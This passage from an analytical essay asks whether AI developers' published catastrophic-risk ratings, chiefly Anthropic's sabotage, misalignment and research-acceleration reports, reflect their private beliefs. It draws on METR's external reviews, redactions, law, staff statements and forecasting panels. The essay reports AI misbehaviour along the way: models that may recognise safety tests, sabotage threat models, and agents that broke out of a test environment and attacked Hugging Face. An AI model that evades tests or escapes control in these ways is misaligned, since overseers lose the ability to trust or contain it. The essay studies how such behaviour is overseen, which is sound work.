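| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, staff interviews | Risk very low | Anthropic's answers to a checklist of key assumptions |
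| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak | The contents of five redacted passages |
| May 2026: automated research, February report | The report and extra private material | Very low, but the report doesn't establish it | Some of the private material |
| October 20, 2026: misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Low, as a best guess | Examples that appear only in the internal version |
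| November 5, 2026: automated research, August report | Private report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Low, but an early-warning threshold may have been passed | Detailed estimates of how fast research was speeding up |

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating every time, but often for different reasons, so its agreement is a weaker endorsement than it seems.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was the most favorable to the company. The reviewers described the evidence as clear and reasonably complete. They also influenced the report itself. An earlier draft of their review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version had 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The reviewers also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it.

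Anthropic had also asked the outside reviewers to comment publicly on its redactions. They found the redactions justified, and said that the only ones that mattered to their assessment concerned how much computing went into training and how the models differed. Readers therefore have an outsider's word, as well as the company's, that the missing text doesn't hide a problem.

In March, METR agreed that sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. But it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It worried that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests, and it had noticed minor misbehaviour that those tests missed.

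METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, was harsher. It found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate research. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own later tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a major field of research.

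In both reviews, part of METR's confidence came from what happened after the model's release. No such evidence will exist for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, so a reviewer has to rely much more on what Anthropic provides.

### A review that the company could have blocked

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the least information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers say they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

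The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples, missing from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

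Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this to be published. But even an unused veto can affect what readers learn, because reviewers who know about it may soften their criticisms. And if a company did block a review, outsiders might never know it existed, so the published reviews could be more favourable than the full set.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the best opportunity so far to compare what a developer told the public with what it wrote in private. It covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but it also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

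Anthropic said in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

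The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a company that wanted readers to think of a number well below 2 would also have written it that way. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers couldn't have discovered this from the public version because it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

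### The acceleration study

METR carried out that review as part of a larger project, published on the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

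METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Taken literally, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, so METR's headline figure of 2 and Anthropic's "factor of 2" don't measure quite the same thing.

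The main evidence that METR could publish was an index that combines many test scores. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Brinsa reports that private scores for unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.

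METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, meaning limits on data, computing or ideas that could slow the acceleration. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in its final assessment. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, which the public can't see, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

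Anthropic says it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give competitors a road map and so increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable, at least for training methods. It is harder to assess for the rest, since only people who have read the redacted passages know how much they would help competitors.

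METR faced limits on what it could see, as well as on what it could publish. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and improving its models' capabilities. One METR team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR pointed out that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

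### Who controls publication

Anthropic has since offered better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

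Not every reviewer gets these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable.

If METR is free to object to a redaction and doesn't, readers can infer that it probably found the redaction reasonable, though they still can't see the redacted evidence. Under the terms of the OpenAI pilot, they couldn't have inferred anything from METR's silence.

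### Publishing a conclusion and publishing its evidence

Reviewers with better access come closer to knowing what the company knows, but everyone else still has to decide how far to trust the reviewers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outsiders shouldn't be asked to make that judgment. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Verifying a claim makes sense if the claim is precise and there is an accepted way to test it. A bank examiner, for example, can check whether a bank holds the capital it reports. But in Cotra's view, AI developers' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk. Outside scientists would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Evaluators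 should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can so readers can form their own views. This would also let other companies copy safety measures that work, and help people tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones.

In the May review, METR could explain to readers why the survey supported so little because it had information about the survey. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion that the risk was very low, METR might have said only that it agreed. The review also shows that counting redactions can miss withheld evidence, since a company can leave evidence out of a document without marking the omission. METR found no specific redactions in the section it reviewed, but that section relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

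The acceleration study, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of this standard. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Cotra thinks readers shouldn't have to take such judgement calls on trust. But much of this material can't realistically be published in full, because some of it could help people misuse the models, and competitors would read it too.

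### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives the state some information that the public doesn't get. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

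For the models that outsiders know least about, California receives only summaries of developers' risk assessments, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator might later be able to read the redacted parts.

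SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, except statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A strategic optimist would fail the good-faith condition, and a developer who sincerely believed an absurdly low estimate could still break the law because the estimate was unreasonable. A court could therefore rule against a company for a misleading and unreasonable statement without deciding whether the company believed it. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

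The law's whistleblower protections could reveal evidence that a company omits from its reports. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, the company can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. The protections don't cover disclosures to journalists, and employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

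Congress could override parts of state AI law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced much of it with federal rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each of their most capable models, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. It requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing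 the risks. The AI Act lets the European Commission enforce the underlying duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

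## Whether the tests work on AI developers' risk assessments

The tests that researchers built for earnings forecasts don't work on the risk ratings AI developers publish today, mainly because nobody will ever announce the true risk from Claude. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. Chen and Jiang couldn't see stock analysts' private signals, but they could still estimate how heavily analysts weighted them because every company in the data eventually announced its earnings. For AI risk, outsiders need a substitute for the outcome, and the available substitutes vary a lot in quality.

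### What the earnings tests need

| Requirement | Earnings forecasts | AI developers' risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Dollars per share | Mostly words, such as "low" |
| A realised outcome | Announced earnings | None so far |
| Many repetitions | About 1.4 million forecasts | A handful of ratings |
| A consensus | The average of other analysts' forecasts | Panel forecasts of different events |
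| A known outcome date | The earnings release | None |
| Incentives that vary independently of the evidence | Sometimes, as when brokerages merge | Hardly ever |

The lack of numbers is the easiest problem to fix. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", the change could have been from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. The sign test requires only the order of the forecast, the consensus and the truth, so it could work with verbal ratings, but all three would have to be on the same scale.

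The lack of an observed outcome is a much bigger problem. Without it, outsiders have only the equation $f - c = k(y - c)$, and even if they know the left side, they don't know $k$ or $y$. Suppose outsiders put a risk at 1% and the developer puts it at 0.1%. The developer may have evidence that points to 0.1% and give it full weight. Or the evidence may point to 0.01%, and the developer gives it half weight on a logarithmic scale. Outsiders would see the same report in both cases, and they couldn't tell from it what the right weight would have been.

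Incentives and evidence tend to change together. During 2026, Anthropic developed more capable models, its tests became less informative, and it prepared to sell shares to the public. If its risk ratings changed, any of these could be the reason.

### How long a clean record would have to be

It might seem that time will supply the outcome, since every year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk is low. But it is very weak evidence. If a developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is $0.99^n$. Outsiders could reject the 1% figure at the usual 5% level only when

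$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.$$

That is 298 developer-years. Five developers with the same risk would need about 60 years each.

Comparing two specific estimates is no faster. A quiet year has a probability of 0.999 if the annual risk is 0.1% and 0.99 if it is 1%, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.009 to 1. Someone who began the year with even odds between the two would end it 50.2% confident in the lower estimate. It would take about 331 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

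These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, which is generous to the tests. A year without incidents from a model that can't hide its reasoning is weak evidence about a model that can, so part of the record goes out of date with each new generation of models.

Smaller disasters may be common enough to count. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave 70%. The experts' figure implies a chance of about 4% a year for the whole industry, or an average wait of 25 years for the first event. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into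 critical infrastructure. Such an event would do little to test a claim that Anthropic's models aren't secretly sabotaging its research.

Publishing a risk report is equivalent to issuing a forecast, so the publication date can't serve as the outcome date. The earnings release matters in Chen and Jiang's timing test because investors are about to learn the truth. A researcher who compared early drafts of a risk report with the published version would be measuring the effects of editing, new test results and reviewers' comments. A review soon after publication may embarrass a developer over a bad argument, but a well-argued rating can still be wrong.

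A model's release is a little closer to an outcome date, because millions of people start using the model and some kinds of misbehaviour would soon become obvious. METR has relied partly on this reasoning, but a release can't expose a model that behaves well until it has a worthwhile opportunity to misbehave.

### Forecasts that do resolve

Developers also make claims that outsiders can check within a year or two, such as whether a model will reach a capability threshold or how much AI is speeding up research. If a developer's claims prove accurate, perhaps outsiders should put more trust in its estimates of catastrophic risk.

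The best evidence on whether accuracy carries over comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

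A good general record didn't guarantee good judgement about AI either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Experts had given it 8.6%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions can be badly calibrated on long, vague ones, and there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI expertise against forecasting skill.

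Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a problem for judging developers by their record, because a developer that rated every danger as negligible would have a perfect record until the first catastrophe.

Evidence about a developer's motives carries over from checkable forecasts to estimates of catastrophe even less well than evidence about its accuracy. If Chen and Jiang are right that strategic forecasters take more care when the truth will soon come out, a strategic developer would probably forecast next spring's test scores honestly but understate the risk of catastrophe. A good record on checkable claims is therefore some evidence of competence but almost none of honesty. A bad record would be more useful, because if a developer's errors kept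 favouring the company even where outsiders could catch them, there would be little reason to trust it where they couldn't.

Developers also have too much control over the results, because they usually write the capability thresholds and run the tests, and they decide which incidents to count. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. A developer could count the attack as one incident or as 700. A company with better monitoring will also find more incidents, and so look more dangerous than a careless one.

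Questions about public events avoid some of this, but people can still dispute what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the institute's survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

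Claims about the speed of AI research are probably the most checkable, since both Anthropic and METR have given figures for it. But METR's range of plausible figures was wide enough to include both an honest estimate and a fairly dishonest one.

### The risk report and the share offering

Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared what analysts told two audiences. Outsiders got a chance to try something similar in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, ten weeks after its August risk report. The filing, an S-1, must warn investors about what could go wrong.

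Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that a company left out, but the company risks little by warning of one that never materialises. Legal liability therefore encourages companies to disclose more in their filings. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued before Anthropic's filing that it would attach consequences to statements that had previously carried none. Repeating its staff's bluntest warnings would hand critics and litigants a damaging document, while playing them down would leave Anthropic's own head of alignment science on record contradicting the filing. State of AI expected Anthropic to describe the danger as ordinary business risks, such as regulation and lawsuits.

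Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warnings that the technology could advance too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation or reputational harm and so "adversely affect our business". But Anthropic also wrote plainly that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages, and that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident. SpaceX, which owns an AI company, used 38 pages for its risk factors.

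Page counts are a poor measure of candour, however, because companies going public routinely list every danger their lawyers can think of. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the relevant parts closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an everyday problem. A company selling shares also wants buyers, so it has an incentive to reassure as well as to be cautious, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

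The two documents don't contradict each other either. In August Anthropic rated the risk from models it had by mid-July, and in October it listed things that could happen, including with models it hasn't built. A risk can be low now and catastrophic later, so an honest company could have written both. Comparing them doesn't measure the gap between report and belief, $r-b$.

The comparison works better on narrow questions that both documents address, such as whether models can recognise safety tests. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its August case, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'* quotes a draft of the prospectus that calls it a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". On this question, Anthropic told investors much the same as it had told everyone else. This is mild evidence in its favour,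 though a company that knows it will soon file a prospectus has good reason to make its earlier statements match.

### Staff who speak out, sign letters or leave

Employees' statements may also show what a developer believes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports his claim that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in public but express fear in private. If he is right, their public optimism is strategic, but the claim is one former employee's account of conversations that nobody else can check.

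Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. This need not conflict with the "low" in the risk report, because Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk and that the worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

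I think outsiders should find Hubinger's second statement more persuasive than the same words in a company document, because an employee who has just said publicly that the company has no plan for its most serious problem doesn't seem to be choosing words to protect the company. The statement suggests that "low" is at least one senior insider's sincere view, but it doesn't show that the view is correct, because Hubinger was citing Anthropic's risk report.

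Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. At NASA, more senior employees were less worried. Marks's claim is an impression rather than a survey result, but if it is right, Anthropic's low ratings don't come from senior staff being unaware of problems.

Private messages are harder to dismiss as marketing. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a company chat that Coxon's comments were "what we've all been saying". It also describes staff at several companies urging executives to pause development. But its sources were a dozen employees, and colleagues who aren't worried have less reason to talk to a reporter.

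The same problem affects open letters. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, signatories asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list, 533 of them from Anthropic employees. The company had about 5,300 staff two months later, so roughly a tenth had signed. The others may have disagreed, been busy or never seen it. Signing wasn't much of a risk at Anthropic, since its chief executive had signed too, yet 267 signatories across the companies still withheld their names. Signatories also endorsed a policy without estimating the risk, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% could sign as readily as someone who thinks it is 50%.

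Interviews and surveys do collect probability estimates, but representative samples are hard to get. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading developers and had published 12 when SMARTmania covered them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

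A much larger survey by AI Impacts, from December 2024, found a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, and half of those who replied gave 10% or more. If everyone had replied, the share giving 10% or more could have been anywhere from 5% to 95%.

Anonymity removes respondents' fear of their employer but not selection bias. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI workers, is running an anonymous survey of staff at the leading developers. It promises not to rank companies, which sensibly removes the temptation to make one's employer look good or bad. But participation is voluntary, and staff with a grievance are more likely to take part. The questions are also about how easily staff can raise concerns, not how large they think the risk is.

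People give up more by resigning than by signing a letter, so resigning is better evidence of sincerity. David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is especially relevant because Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its major launches. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson wrote that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Robinson also couldn't recall a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. This is a serious criticism of how OpenAI manages risk, but Robinson didn't say that the published ratings differed from what their writers believed.

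People who stay are harder to interpret. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work was reducing the danger, so staying is consistent with either a high or a low risk estimate. Over time, departures could change who writes the risk reports. If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, even if they are all sincere.

### Outside panels as a consensus

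Chen and Jiang could average other analysts' forecasts to measure the consensus. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In mid-2026 they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

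| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are medians and cover every AI system. Anthropic's rating covers only its own models at one date, and it includes harms far short of killing a tenth of humanity. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, the 1% figure is about 0.2% a year for all developers together. Anthropic's "low" could be above or below its share of that. We therefore don't know whether the company is more optimistic than outsiders, and any suspicion of biased or strategic optimism depends on that.

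The panel's estimate also depends on how fast AI is progressing, which developers know more about than anyone. Its estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A developer whose private information is mostly about the pace of research might honestly report a much higher or lower risk than the panel, even if it agrees with the panel about everything else.

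The experts disagree a great deal among themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half of the variance in the forecasts comes from differences between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Some panellists work in industry, so their forecasts may already include inside information. The answers also depend on who is on the panel. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* said that the event where the survey was held mainly attracted people who already shared certain views, and someone replied that this was fair for a meeting about existential risk.

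### Whether developers gain from sounding safe or dangerous

A test for strategic optimism also has to assume that developers gain by understating risk, but many critics think they gain by exaggerating it. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the industry. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of September's warnings might be marketing ahead of the share offerings. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary) lists the usual suspicions that dire predictions advertise how powerful the products are, make the companies look like the best people to control them, or encourage rules that favour the leading companies.

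AI developers can have a commercial motive to emphasize danger. Warning that a product might end the world can make it sound worth buying, and a rich company can follow expensive safety rules more easily than its smaller rivals can. Anthropic has built much of its brand on taking the danger seriously. When asked about marketing in the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a developer pays her salary.

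Exaggeration for marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's resignation and what followed. As State of AI points out, no bank organising a huge share sale wants the company's head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan. Marketing also doesn't explain why employees wrote the same things to one another in private, unless they expected the messages to leak.

Some of Anthropic's caution has also hurt its competitive position. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, giving up much of its lead. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that rivals advertise their looser ones to biologists. People who thought the danger was imaginary probably wouldn't have made these choices, although Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of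 them. The choices are also much stronger evidence of concern about hacking and biological weapons than about misalignment.

Anthropic's critics can point to spending in the other direction, including huge sums on computing to accelerate AI research, as if the company thinks the risk is small. Coxon argues that Anthropic understands the risk and races anyway because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. If so, we can't infer its estimate of the risk from its spending.

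The two accusations are compatible because they concern different statements. A developer could gain by saying that AI in general will soon be dangerous and also by saying that the model it sells today is safe. Stock analysts seem to do something similar when they forecast earnings too high early in the year and too low just before the announcement. A researcher therefore has to decide, before looking at the data, whether the developer gains by overstating or understating the risk in each statement. Otherwise any result can be read as either honest or strategic. For example, Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" could be candour if the company has a reason to hide the risk, or alarmism if it has a reason to inflate it.

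### Reviewers who see the evidence

A reviewer who sees the developer's private evidence can partly replace the missing outcome. Suppose the reviewer weights that evidence efficiently and arrives at the estimate $m = c + h(y-c)$. Then

$$f - m = (k-h)(y-c) = \left(1 - \frac{h}{k}\right)(f-c).$$

This is Chen and Jiang's regression with the reviewer's estimate in place of the outcome. It improves on the original because luck affects a good reviewer's estimate much less than it affects outcomes. In principle, a single case is enough. If outsiders put a risk at 1%, the developer at 0.01% and the reviewer at 0.1%, the developer has gone below the consensus by a factor of 100 when the evidence justified a factor of 10. On a log scale, it has given its evidence twice as much weight as it should have.

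No reviewer weights evidence perfectly, so the formula measures whether the developer trusts its evidence more than the reviewer does. The formula won't detect a mistake they both make. Reviewers who depend on the company for access, or who share its assumptions about which dangers matter, are likely to share some of its mistakes.

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest to this, but they mostly rate risk in the same coarse words as the company. Two parties can both say "low" when one means 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 200. The written reasoning is more informative than the ratings. For example, METR found that Anthropic had put too much weight on its staff survey about automated research, even though METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds.

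It couldn't determine why Anthropic had relied on the survey. The staff may have thought the survey was good evidence, or someone may have liked its result. A reviewer who sees only the evidence and the rating has the same problem as an economist studying an analyst's forecasts. To judge motive, the reviewer needs to know what the people who produced the rating believed.

### Designs that could work

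Sealed estimates could provide private numbers to compare with the published rating. Before anyone decides on that rating, each employee who worked on the assessment would write down a probability for a precisely defined event. An outside body would hold the answers and open them a few years later, when they are no longer commercially sensitive, as the Federal Reserve delays publishing its staff forecasts. The developer would also have to publish a number, or at least say in advance what range of probabilities "low" covers.

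This would measure $r-b$ directly, without waiting for a catastrophe or for centuries to pass without one. Adding an estimate from a reviewer who saw the same evidence would also help with sincere bias. The figures below are invented.

| Published | Staff's sealed median | Reviewer | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | The company shaded its report |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | The staff sincerely believe a figure the reviewer thinks too low |
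| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | Some of each |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | No sign of either, unless everyone shares an error |

Staff would know someone would eventually open the envelope, and a sealed figure ten times the published one could be awkward in court. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might encourage them to write down the published figure. The scheme would probably need to report only medians and protect individual answers from lawsuits. It would also have to include everyone who worked on the assessment, or a random sample of them, to avoid the selection bias that undermines letters and voluntary surveys.

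Sealed estimates wouldn't detect motivated belief, because staff who had persuaded themselves that a model was safe would give the same figure in private as in public. To test for it, a researcher could ask assessors at two developers to rate both companies' evidence, with the names removed as far as possible. If each group rated its own company's models as safer than the other group did, loyalty or self-persuasion would be a likely cause. Competitors would be reluctant to exchange this evidence, so former employees or reviewers with full access might have to do the rating. People would also often recognise their own company's models, even with the names removed.

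Another approach is to compare ratings before and after a change in what a rating triggers. Behn and colleagues made a similar comparison between German banks' estimates that set capital requirements and ones that didn't. Anthropic has already made such a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz reports a critic's complaint that the third version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give adequate assurances about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

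Under the old rule, a high risk rating could have forced Anthropic to stop. If the company had been understating risks to avoid this, its risk ratings should rise once the rule is gone. To test this, Anthropic could rate the same old model under both rules, using the same evidence. Researchers could instead compare ratings for dangers that still trigger consequences with ratings for dangers that no longer do. Simply comparing ratings from before and after the change won't work, because newer models are more capable and their ratings might rise anyway.

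Future regulation would offer a better opportunity if governments planned for it. A regulator could phase in a rule blocking risky models, starting with a randomly chosen half of the risk categories, while developers kept rating all of them. If ratings fell only in the categories where a high rating could now block a model, evidence about the models couldn't explain the drop. Researchers would need numerical ratings from several developers, because a few companies rating a few risk categories once or twice a year would produce very little data.

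Reviewers with employee-level access could take a simpler step now and read drafts of the risk assessments. If a rating drops from "low" to "very low" between two versions with no new test result, the change needs an explanation, and the margin comments may contain one. As with Exxon's memos, this would work best before people learned to keep their doubts out of the comments.
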